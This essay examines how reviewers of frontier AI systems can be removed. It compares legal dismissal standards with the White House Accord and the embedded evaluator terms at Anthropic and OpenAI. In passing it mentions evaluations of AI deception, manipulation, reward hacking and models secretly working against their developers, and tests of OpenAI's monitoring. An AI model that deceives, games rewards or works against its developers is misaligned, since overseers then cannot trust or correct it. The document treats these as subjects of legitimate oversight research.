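# Removal protections and the independence of frontier AI reviewers

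## Who reviews frontier AI systems, and who can remove them?

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build them. No fixed line separates them from other models. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 provides for a classified benchmarking process to decide which models qualify as "covered frontier models", according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Governments single these models out because they might help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon, or might break into computer systems without being told to.

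Frontier AI developers test their own models, but they also want to sell them, so other people check the work. A reviewer here is any person or body that assesses a frontier AI system or its developer's safety practices and is meant to judge independently of the developer. Most reviewers can be dismissed at will by someone who may dislike their findings. Older professions, such as judging and financial auditing, have rules that limit who can dismiss their members and why. If a company may dismiss a reviewer for fraud but not for being wrong, it cannot dismiss one over an unwelcome finding by calling it a mistake, but it also cannot dismiss one who keeps making mistakes.

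### Four kinds of reviewer

Outside evaluators work under an agreement with the company whose models they test. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) says that METR, a prominent nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, gets access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, and compute credits (free computing power) from the labs it works with. This is an opinion piece arguing for a network of research institutes with their own money, but the dependence it describes is real. Organisations without a relationship with a lab often cannot get full access to its models and training data. Hatheway also writes that nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power is privately owned. If that is roughly right, an evaluator that falls out with one lab has few other places to work. An embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer who works inside an AI company with access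 to its internal systems, has a closer version of the same arrangement, on terms that the two sides negotiate.

Licensed or statutory auditors have their role because a law requires an audit or because a public authority has approved them to do it. They are very new in AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) cites an Illinois law that calls for safety audits and California laws, signed in October 2026, that create a process for validating AI auditors. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would add independent verification organisations, which are private bodies licensed by the government to assess AI developers. Under a licensing system, the company may be able to switch to another auditor, but the public authority decides whether the auditor can work in the field at all.

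Some reviewers, such as safety teams, are employees of the company. In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss an employee without giving a reason, subject to exceptions such as laws against retaliation. A safety team counts as a reviewer only to the extent that the company intends it to judge independently of the people who want to ship the product. Board committees are more independent of management. Shareholders elect the directors, and the board assigns directors to the committees. A director can be independent of the chief executive's staff and still depend on a founder who holds most of the votes to keep the seat.

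Governments also have their own evaluators. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements, as Hatheway points out. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026. CAISI can therefore lose its position if the administration replaces its leadership or if a company stops cooperating. Expert panels are a looser form of public review, in which an authority asks outside specialists for advice without making them civil servants. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, provides for a scientific panel of independent experts whom the European Commission selects.

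The table shows the usual arrangement for each type of reviewer. AI audit statutes are too new for there to be a settled practice, so the row on licensed auditors is based on financial auditing.

| Reviewer | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluator under contract | The company, by agreement with the evaluator | The company, in fees or computing power; donors, for some nonprofits | The company, by ending the contract or withdrawing access |
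| Licensed or statutory auditor | The company, from among auditors whom a public authority has approved | The company | The company, by ending the engagement; the authority, by taking away the licence |
| Company safety team | Management | The company | Management, by dismissing or reassigning staff or closing the team |
| Board committee | The board, from among its directors | The company | The board, by changing the committee; shareholders, by voting directors out |
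| Government evaluator | The government department in charge | The public | The government, by replacing the head or reorganising the office; the company, by withdrawing access where testing is voluntary |
| Expert panel | The authority that convenes it | Usually the same authority | The same authority, by ending appointments or dissolving the panel |

Whoever pays a reviewer can usually remove it too. The main exceptions are a nonprofit evaluator funded by donations and a government office funded by taxes, but both still need the company they review to give them access.

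### How a reviewer loses the position

Removal is any act that ends a reviewer's role early. Employees and officials can be dismissed, and outside firms can have their contracts terminated. A company can also withdraw an evaluator's access to the model. This is less visible because the contract stays in force and the company may even keep paying, but an evaluator who cannot query the model has nothing to review. An auditor can lose its licence, which bars it from auditing any company. Whoever created a post can also abolish it, which removes the reviewer without a formal dismissal.

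CAISI's director, Collin Burns, left in the spring of 2026 after being asked to resign. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, drawing on Washington Post reporting, attributes his departure to the White House's discovery that Burns had once worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Arvind Raman then became acting head. Raman directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI.

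Burns formally resigned, but he did so at a superior's request, which ended his role early just as a dismissal would, so it makes sense to count his departure as a removal. Fall's departure is different, since neither report suggests that anyone pushed him out. The reported objection to Burns was his past employer, and the press accounts give no sign that he had produced a finding the White House disliked. The objection could be described as a worry about conflicts of interest, and it is fair to ask about a former employer when the job is to evaluate that employer's models. But MeriTalk's account mentions no inquiry into whether Burns had a hidden conflict or had only worked there in the past.

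The office, like its director, is vulnerable. The current administration created CAISI by reorganising the former AI Safety Institute, and Hatheway cites industry sources who told the New York Times that the institute had been "sidelined". Representative Jay Obernolte of California wants Congress to write CAISI into law as a permanent unit of NIST. Such a statute would make the office harder to abolish, but it would not protect the director unless it also covered dismissal.

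Non-renewal is related to removal but separate from it. A reviewer's term or contract ends and nobody extends it. Most rules require no grounds for this, because letting a contract end on the agreed date breaks no promise. For a reviewer who hoped to stay, the result is much the same as being dismissed, and the possibility exists from the first day of the contract.

### The four parts of a removal protection

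A reviewer who serves at will can be removed without a stated reason, while one with for-cause protection can be removed only on grounds listed in a law, charter or contract. A removal protection has four parts: the grounds, the decider (who judges whether a ground exists), the procedure (notice, evidence and a chance to answer) and the remedy (what the reviewer gets if the removal was wrongful). People who want to make a reviewer independent tend to focus on the grounds.

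Three grounds for removal are common. Misconduct is culpable behaviour, such as fraud, a hidden conflict of interest, a serious breach of confidence or wilful neglect of the work. Incapacity means that a reviewer cannot do the work, through no fault of their own, because of illness, for example, or because their expertise is out of date, which can happen quickly in this field. Honest error is a wrong finding reached in good faith and with ordinary care. A strict list of grounds includes misconduct and leaves out one or both of the others.

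Suppose an AI company hires an evaluator for one year at $600,000. The contract allows early termination only for fraud or a serious breach of confidence, which is about as narrow as grounds for termination get. At the end of month eight, the evaluator reports that the safeguards against biological misuse do not work in the new model, which the company wants to launch in month nine.

If the contract also lets the company decide whether a breach of confidence has occurred, the company can find an email the evaluator sent to a colleague outside the project, call it a serious breach and cut off access the same afternoon. This is pretext, the use of a permitted ground to hide another motive for removal. The evaluator may sue and may win. But if the remedy is only the unpaid part of the fee, the company owes $200,000 (four months out of twelve) and pays it long after the launch. That sum is probably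 small compared with the cost of delaying a frontier model.

A company that is willing to wait doesn't need to invent a reason to remove an evaluator. It can receive the report, wait four months and let the contract lapse. The report still stands, but the company gives its next model to a different evaluator, who has presumably heard why the last one left.

Suppose the contract keeps the same two grounds for removal, fraud and leaks, but an arbitrator whom neither side controls decides whether there was a breach. The evaluator sees the accusation in writing and can answer it, and it keeps its access until the arbitrator rules. The contract runs for several years and cannot be renewed. The email now does little to help the company remove the evaluator. But the evaluator is just as well protected if its finding was wrong because it misread its own test logs, and if it made the same mistake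 on the previous two models. Neither fraud nor a leak has occurred, so the company must keep the evaluator until the term ends. Leaving error and incapacity off the list of grounds can therefore lead to entrenched poor judgement, a run of bad decisions that continues because no rule allows removal for them.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the most prominent American commitment to outside review of frontier AI, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". An order of the same day directs federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* lists the companies' signatories: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang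 (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta).

The companies committed themselves to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they are meant to keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
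2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the internal teams and the auditors, receives their reports and sees to it that the company deals with what they find.

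Of the reviewers in the table, only the safety team, the outside evaluator and the board committee appear here. The government gets no review role of its own. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but the National Law Review points out that it has no legal force, carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The signatories acknowledged that "over time" it might make sense to turn the four layers into law. Crowell & Moring compared the accord to the voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained from a similar group of companies in 2023.

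The accord's only condition on a company's choice of external auditor is that the auditor be "independent", and it has no rules on dismissal. This reading is based on the passages reproduced by Republic World and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which run from the opening declaration through all four layers to the closing lines about future legislation. Under the third layer, a company agrees to "partner with" an auditor, but the accord sets no minimum term, lists no grounds for ending the partnership and requires no outside approval to end it. The National Law Review's analysis adds that the accord does not define "independent", require any qualifications or give the government a role in selecting or approving auditors. The accord also does not require publication of the audit reports, so the public might not learn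 what an auditor found or that the auditor had left.

The nearest thing to a protection is the board committee's duty to "oversee" the auditors. The accord does not give the committee the power to hire or dismiss anyone. It also leaves open what the committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem, as the National Law Review notes. It would therefore be generous to read the accord's fourth layer as equivalent to the arrangement in American listed companies, where the board's audit committee appoints the financial auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work.

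On 3 December 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the dates from the White House statement. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and they "will aim" to have the independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027. If a company meets these dates but doesn't beat them, management will choose the auditor and draft the contract, because the committee that oversees the auditor won't meet until a month after the auditor is hired.

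The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Those standards could in principle cover the dismissal of auditors, though the companies being audited would write them. Until the standards cover dismissal, an auditor under the accord has only the protection its own contract provides. If that contract lets the company end it at any time and for any reason, the company can do so without violating the accord.

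## Which grounds for dismissal do existing rules allow?

An AI company and its auditor can agree on any removal clause they like, but their lawyers will probably copy wording from the rules for public offices, courts and financial auditing. Some of that wording is more than three hundred years old. Small differences in wording determine whether a reviewer can lose the job over a finding the company disputes, a plain mistake or a long illness.

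### Disagreement, error and incapacity

Suppose an evaluator tests whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon. The company might come to want a different evaluator in any of these cases:

1. Disputed finding: the evaluator reports that the safeguards fail, because a persistent user got the model to describe part of a laboratory procedure. The company's biologists read the same transcripts and think the description is too vague to help anyone.
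2. Single error: the evaluator's scoring program counted refusals as harmful answers. The evaluator had checked the program with ordinary care, and withdraws the finding on seeing the logs.
3. Repeated error: the same fault spoils the next two reviews, although the company pointed it out after the first.
4. Incapacity: the evaluator is in hospital for five months, or knows how to test chatbots but not agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own).
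5. Misconduct: the evaluator leaks unreleased results to a journalist, or hides a shareholding in a competitor.
6. Lapse: the company states no complaint and lets the contract run out.

The first four should be kept separate, because not all of them involve an established error by the reviewer. Nobody has shown that the disputed finding is wrong, and perhaps nobody ever will. Both sides do accept that the refusals were miscounted, once they have looked at the logs. Incapacity concerns the reviewer rather than any particular finding, since an evaluator may be unable to do the next review despite having made no mistakes in the earlier ones.

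A rule can bar removal for disagreement but allow it for error, or bar both and allow removal for incapacity. Under the first kind of rule, the company will probably call a disputed finding an error, and the reviewer's job then depends on whether the person deciding the case can read the logs and tell an error from a disagreement.

### At will and "for cause"

The loosest standard is service at will. A US president can usually remove an executive branch appointee at any time without giving a reason, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fixed Term and “For Cause” Removal Provisions* (2026). A fixed term alone "might inhibit, but not prevent" a removal.

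Older law had the opposite default. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Jane Manners in Support of Respondents*, Manners (2025) explains that in early modern England an office granted for a term of years was its holder's property, which even the king could not ordinarily take back. When the first US Congress gave federal marshals four-year terms in 1789, it added that they were "removable from office at pleasure". Manners argues that Congress would not have needed to add this if the power had been obvious. Manners, a law professor at Fordham University, wrote the brief in support of an official whom President Trump had dismissed, so it is advocacy as well as history. Neither default governs a private contract, but the dispute gives evaluators good reason not to rely on a contract that fixes a term and has no rule on early termination.

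People who can remove someone at will may also choose not to. Kastor, Katz and Rosenblum (2026), in *Officer Removal in the Early Republic*, followed the careers of federal officeholders and found that early presidents rarely removed those who served at their pleasure. Most vacancies came from resignation, and the next most common cause was abolition of the office. That restraint came from a shared understanding of what the power was for. AI companies and their evaluators have worked together for only a few years and have had little time to form such an understanding.

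The phrase "for cause", with no list of causes, is somewhat stricter. Manners and Menand (2026) distinguish statutes that use it alone from those that name specific causes. Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, serve fourteen-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss Governor Lisa Cook over an allegation that she had made false statements on mortgage documents before she took office. The government argued that "cause" included any concern about a person's conduct, ability, fitness or competence. Cook argued that it meant only poor performance in office or ineligibility to hold it.

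In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court rejected both readings by five votes to four. The majority required a "substantial threshold" for cause and said the key issue was whether the stated cause implied "an unfitness for the place" or was an attempt to get a "more congenial" replacement. The majority reasoned that without such a limit, any past misstep could be a pretext for removal, and a governor would know this when deciding how to vote.

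That test would suit an AI evaluator well, but it is less solid than it looks, because the majority tied the threshold to the Federal Reserve's special history and did not fully define "cause". It decided the case on procedure, finding that Cook should have received an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) points out that presidents can still dismiss governors if they establish cause more carefully. The majority also relied on a 1903 Maryland case that compared cause to "inefficiency" or "incompetency". An evaluator could therefore probably be removed "for cause" for repeatedly making the same mistake, but not for reaching an unwelcome conclusion.

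### Inefficiency, neglect and malfeasance

The usual American grounds for dismissal are the three in the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets the president remove a commissioner for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office" (FindLaw, *Federal Trade Commission established; membership; vacancies; seal*). The Supreme Court held in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) that Congress meant these to be the only grounds. In June 2026 the Court nevertheless allowed Trump to remove a commissioner (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*), but anyone drafting a contract or charter can still use the Act's wording.

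The phrase "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office" is common, but *The Three Permissions* (Manners and Menand, 2021) notes that neither Congress nor the courts have defined its three terms. They have had little occasion to do so. Congress first used the list for a federal commission in 1887, and the first presidential removal for cause that Bamzai (2018) identifies came under William Howard Taft, who took office in 1909. Taft set up a formal committee of inquiry before he dismissed two members of the Board of General Appraisers, which handled tariff disputes.

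Manners's brief uses older cases and state statutes to define the grounds for removal. On her account, neglect of duty is a sustained failure to perform official duties that causes specific harm to the body to which the officer owes them. Malfeasance is an unlawful act in the course of those duties. Inefficiency became a ground later. In 1843 Indiana, in debt after fraud and waste had consumed its investments in canals and railroads, made the prison superintendent and the court's sheriff removable for "inefficiency" as well as for misconduct and neglect. The term targeted officers who wasted public money through ineptitude. It did not cover minor shortcomings or policy disagreements, and an officer could not be removed for inefficiency just because someone else would have been more efficient.

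Some supporters of presidential power read the list much more broadly. According to Manners and Menand, they think it lets a president dismiss officials who do not follow presidential directives. A company that adopted that reading could order an evaluator to rescore a test and dismiss it for refusing. The older English cases support a narrower reading. In *Rex v. Corporation of Wells* (1767), a court held that an officer who gave advice against the mayor's admonition had not breached his duty, because he owed that duty to the town and not to the mayor. The same argument applies to an AI company's evaluator only if the contract says the evaluator owes its duty to someone besides management, such as the board or the public.

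The National Labor Relations Act, which the U.S. Congress passed in 1935, has a stricter version. Its removal clause, quoted by the Civitas Institute, lets the president remove a member of the National Labor Relations Board, after notice and a hearing, for neglect of duty or malfeasance "but for no other cause". The clause omits inefficiency, the ground that most plainly covers a diligent but inept official. The phrase "but for no other cause" also leaves much less room to argue that the list is only a set of examples. In *Shurtleff v. United States*, a 1903 case about a customs appraiser, the statute named all three causes, but the appraiser still lost because he had no fixed term, as the Supreme Court recalled in *Cook*.

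### Misbehaviour, incapacity and impeachment

Many Commonwealth countries allow senior judges to be removed only for "misbehaviour or incapacity". Under section 72 of the Australian constitution, the Governor-General can remove a High Court judge only if both houses of Parliament ask for it in the same session on the ground of "proved misbehaviour or incapacity". India's constitution sets the same two grounds for removing Supreme Court judges.

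The first ground comes from the old English tenure "during good behaviour", which other officials also held. In *Harcourt v. Fox* (1693), one of the cases in Manners's brief, a new earl tried to replace a county clerk with his own man. The court accepted that the earl might know best who was fit for the job. But Parliament had given the clerk the post for as long as he behaved well, so the court kept him in place even if the earl had a better candidate.

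Under the Commonwealth standard, Parliament can remove a judge for "incapacity", which covers a judge too ill to follow a trial. A member of the National Labor Relations Board with the same illness has arguably committed neither neglect nor malfeasance, so the Commonwealth standard is looser on this point. It is less clear whether incapacity also covers a healthy judge who is bad at the work. For AI reviewers, this second question is more pressing, because their expertise may go out of date long before their health fails.

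In the United States, federal judges serve "during good Behaviour", and Congress can remove them by impeachment for "Treason, Bribery, or other high Crimes and Misdemeanors". The House of Representatives brings the charges, and conviction needs two thirds of the Senate. Madison's notes in *The Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787* show that on 27 August 1787 the delegates voted down John Dickinson's proposal to let the executive remove judges at the request of both houses, much as in Britain. During the debate on who should replace a disabled president, Dickinson also asked how far the term "disability" extended and who was to judge it, questions that apply to every incapacity clause.

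The delegates came close to making bad administration a ground for impeachment. *The Records of the Federal Convention of 1787* (Farrand, 1911) prints Madison's notes for 8 September, when the draft allowed the president to be impeached only for treason and bribery. George Mason thought this would miss many great and dangerous offences and moved to add "maladministration". Madison objected that such a vague term would mean the president served at the pleasure of the Senate. Gouverneur Morris thought an election every four years would prevent maladministration. Mason withdrew the word and proposed "other high crimes and misdemeanors".

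Madison's objection is still the best argument for leaving poor performance off a list of grounds for dismissal. He worried that a hostile Senate could find maladministration in anybody's record, and an AI company could likewise find "poor methodology" in any reviewer's record. Morris's argument is weaker when applied to judges, who face no elections. The delegates worded the clause with a four-year president in mind, then extended it the same day to all civil officers, including judges.

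*James Madison's Notes of the Constitutional Convention (July 20, 1787)* records Rufus King's argument that judges who serve during good behaviour need a forum to try their misbehaviour, whereas electors would periodically judge an executive with a limited term. By the same reasoning, an AI company can accept very strict grounds for dismissing a reviewer if the contract is short, because it will soon have a chance to choose again.

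Impeachment has no ground for incapacity. The Senate worked around this in 1804 when it removed John Pickering, a federal judge in NewHampshire, even though his son had told the senators that his father was insane. A rule with no proper way to remove someone who can't do the job may lead people to describe illness as misconduct.

### Data protection officials and financial auditors

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has a more modern pair of grounds for dismissal. Each member state has at least one authority to enforce it, and under Article 53(4) a member of such an authority can be dismissed only for "serious misconduct" or for no longer fulfilling "the conditions required for the performance of the duties". The word "serious" rules out trivial breaches, and neither ground mentions the quality of the member's decisions.

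How much the second ground covers depends on what counts as a condition. On a narrow reading, conditions are only formal requirements, such as a legal qualification. But Article 53(2) requires each member to have the "qualifications, experience and skills" for the work. If skill is a condition, a member whose skill has lapsed no longer fulfils it. The ground would then cover an evaluator who cannot test agents, if testing agents is part of the job. A government might also be able to present a series of disputed decisions as proof of lost skill. Because the ground says "no longer", it does not seem to cover a member who never had the skill.

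Financial auditing is the closest of these fields to AI evaluation, because the company under review usually pays the reviewer. Article 38 of the EU's Statutory Audit Directive, as consolidated in March (European Union, 2026), requires member states to allow the dismissal of an auditor only on "proper grounds". It does not list those grounds, but it excludes differences of opinion on accounting treatments or audit procedures. The rule in the European Union's *Appointment and Dismissal* (2006) was almost identical, and the EU later extended it to opinions on sustainability reporting. Members of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about online content, have a similar protection, since the board's trustees may not remove them over their content decisions.

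Three other rules in the directive support this one:

- The shareholders' meeting appoints the auditor. A member state may allow another method only if it keeps the choice independent of the executives.
- If an auditor is dismissed or resigns during the term, both the company and the auditor must inform the public oversight authority and give an adequate explanation of the reasons. This makes it harder to pass off a forced departure as a voluntary one.
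- For listed companies, banks and other "public-interest entities", the oversight authority can ask a court to dismiss the auditor on proper grounds. So can shareholders with at least 5 percent of the votes or capital.

Article 38 expressly protects disagreement but does not mention error or incapacity. National law can treat both as proper grounds for dismissal, and prolonged illness would presumably qualify. Error is harder to classify, because a company that says "you used the wrong procedure" is both accusing the auditor of a mistake and expressing a different opinion on audit procedure. If any argument about method counts as a divergence of opinion, the rule protects even an auditor whose method was plainly wrong, but if the protection ends whenever the company can call the method wrong, auditors get very little from it. Article 38 doesn't specify how to separate error from disagreement,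 so national courts have to decide.

### The six cases under each standard

The table treats each standard as if it were the removal clause in the evaluator's contract. "Yes" means the clause allows removal in that case or, in the last column, that the company can let the contract lapse. Most entries are interpretations of the wording, because courts have decided few comparable cases.

| Standard | Disputed finding | Single error | Repeated error | Incapacity | Misconduct | Lapse |
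|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At will | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "For cause", as in *Cook* | No | Probably not | Probably | Probably | Yes, if serious and related to the work | Yes |
| Inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance | No, unless disobedience counts | Only if grave | Probably, as inefficiency | Outdated expertise probably; illness unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Neglect or malfeasance only | No | Probably not | Unclear | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
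| Misbehaviour or incapacity | No | No | Unclear | Illness yes; outdated expertise unclear | Yes | Judges usually serve until a retirement age |
| GDPR Article 53(4) | No | No | Unclear | Probably, if it lasts | Yes, if serious | Yes |
| Audit Directive Article 38 | No | Unclear | Probably | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Impeachment | No | No | No | No, despite Pickering | Yes, if grave | Federal judges have no fixed term |

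All the standards except service at will protect a reviewer from dismissal over a disputed finding, and allow removal for a serious leak or a hidden conflict of interest. They differ mainly on whether error and incapacity are grounds for removal. Strict grounds also don't protect a reviewer whose term ends without being renewed. Judges don't face this risk because their appointments have no renewal date, but few AI companies are likely to offer an evaluator a contract on those terms.

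The entries for incapacity are written for lasting problems, so an evaluator who is ill for five months and then recovers is a harder case. In *Rex v. Leicester* (1767), also in Manners's brief, an English court held that four months away from the post was not enough to remove a municipal officer. But four months is a long time in AI development, and a company with a launch planned may not be able to wait. A temporary substitute would suit both sides better than dismissal.

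### Is repeated error "inefficiency" or "neglect"?

The evaluator in the third case has miscounted refusals in three reviews in a row, twice after a warning. If the contract lists inefficiency as a ground for dismissal, the company has a good argument. Manners describes an inefficient officer as one whose actions show that he "could not be relied on" to do the job, and three identical mistakes are fair evidence of that. Even one grave failure may be enough, since Manners cites an 1880 New York case in which "inefficiency" described a city engineer who had built a faulty arch out of bad material. The evaluator could reply that the word was meant for waste of public money, and that a false alarm wastes none. It could also argue that a scoring fault is minor if it changed a few numbers but not the conclusion.

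Neglect is harder to establish, because the evaluator did the work but did it badly. In a New York case of 1850, a judge wrote of a duty that an officer had "neglected, or performed in an improper manner", which suggests that he saw these as two different failings. English courts also set a high bar. In *Rex v. Richardson* (1758), one knowing neglect of a duty was not enough to remove an officer when nobody had shown that it interfered with the town's business. The company's best argument is probably that the evaluator knew about the fault after the first review. If the contract obliged it to correct known faults, leaving the program unrepaired was a failure to perform that duty. By then the error may no longer be an honest one, since ordinary care includes fixing what someone has already pointed out. Without such an obligation, the company has to argue that doing a job badly is the same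 as not doing it.

Even malfeasance can cover an honest mistake. In *Harris v. Hanson* (1834), a coroner in Maine seized a wagon that he wrongly believed belonged to a debtor. The court called this malfeasance because he had used his office to do something the law prohibited. The suit was for money, on a bond that guaranteed his faithful performance, so it does not settle whether the same mistake would justify dismissal. An evaluator that attacks another company's server during a security test, sincerely believing that the server is part of the exercise, comes much closer to what the coroner did than one that reports a wrong test result, which is not an unlawful act.

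Whether an error counts as neglect also depends on whom it harms. Manners's version requires harm to the body to which the officer owes the duty. A false alarm harms the company by delaying a launch. If the scoring fault ran the other way and counted harmful answers as refusals, the company would get an early launch and a clean report, while the public would bear the harm. If only the company can invoke the removal clause, it has little reason to use it against an evaluator whose mistakes benefit it. The Audit Directive partly addresses this problem by letting the oversight authority and a minority of shareholders ask a court to dismiss an auditor. An AI contract that lets only the company invoke the clause has no equivalent, however well it defines neglect.

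## What do embedded evaluators' agreements say about ending the work?

Embedded evaluators began work at Anthropic in October 2026, and OpenAI signed up four organisations for similar work a month later. The companies and the evaluators have disclosed a fair amount about who goes in, what they can see and what they may publish, but much less about how the work can end. Without a termination clause to read, outsiders can't tell whether an evaluator could lose the job over a disputed finding or a plain mistake. They have to use other terms, such as the length of the job and the right to publish, to estimate how well the evaluator is protected.

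### Anthropic and METR

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" the same month. In talks over the terms, both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic later became more open.

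Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work and that METR would publish its results. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. According to CNA, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question those redactions as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story, lists the same three categories as material that Anthropic may ask METR to remove from a report. Both accounts may be right, since people who work in a company's office for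 months will come across some restricted material.

Neither account gives an end date, a notice period, grounds for termination or a rule about what METR may publish if the arrangement ends early. The contract may well contain a termination clause, but none is public. The publication rule probably matters most. If METR may still publish after Anthropic ends the arrangement, it can report whatever it had found by then. But if it may publish only assessments completed under the agreement, Anthropic could block an unwelcome one by cutting off access before METR finishes it.

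Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks. The comparison is fair with respect to access, but those inspectors work for the regulator, and a bank that dislikes their findings cannot remove them. Anthropic itself chose METR, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that METR could stay if Anthropic wanted it to leave.

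METR is the only evaluator on the top tier of a system that Anthropic is still developing:

- Bottom tier: evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Middle tier: evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly.
- Top tier: evaluators have access like an employee's, with publication rights similar to those of the middle tier.

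SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on the bottom tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards. Anthropic will therefore decide whether to promote SecureBio soon after reading its review. The accounts do not mention demotion, but Anthropic can presumably move an evaluator down as well as up. If it moved METR from the top tier to the bottom, it would regain control over publication without ending the contract.

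### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) introduced pilots with Transluce, Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire. OpenAI presented the pilots as support for its White House Accord commitments, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI did not mention Altman's much stronger promise.

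Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the most detailed terms. From early December, its staff have six weeks on site to examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists these conditions, among others:

- OpenAI reviews and approves each embedded staff member in advance. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
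- Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.
- OpenAI receives the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Disagreements go first to a contact person at OpenAI, then to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

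None of the listed terms covers an early end to the pilot. The escalation route applies to disagreements about "access, redactions, or other conditions", which could include a dispute over termination. But Transluce does not say whether the committee can overrule management, how fast it must respond, or whether the staff keep their access in the meantime. If the committee took three weeks to reply, half the pilot would be over. The committee is also part of OpenAI's governance, so it is a weaker safeguard than an arbitrator whom neither side controls.

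Sending the unredacted findings to the committee is still useful because it prevents management from keeping a bad result from the board by redacting the public version. It is less clear what the committee would receive if OpenAI ended the pilot in week four, when Transluce might have only notes.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, has more time. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. Apollo will publish one report on whether training rewards such behavior, and another on whether it shows up in tests and internal use and whether anyone could detect it. OpenAI may ask for redactions, including of the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable", according to an Apollo thread quoted by Mowshowitz. Apollo may explain how the redactions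 affect its conclusions. The published accounts of these terms do not include a termination clause either.

METR's work at OpenAI consists of two assessments, and OpenAI has committed more firmly to the first. In that one, METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards). METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run and the "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements". OpenAI has agreed only preliminarily to the second, a test of its monitoring, so it would not need a termination clause to drop it.

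It is doubtful whether Goodfire counts as a reviewer. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. An acquisition would have ended Goodfire's independence without a dismissal, so a for-cause clause would not have prevented it.

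### What OpenAI's 2025 contracts allowed

The contracts that OpenAI used before the pilots may explain why termination clauses are so hard to find. In November 2025, OpenAI published *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) along with excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. The excerpts contain no termination clause, but they define "Confidential Information" to include "the terms and conditions of this Agreement". An evaluator who signed such a contract could not publish its termination clause without permission.

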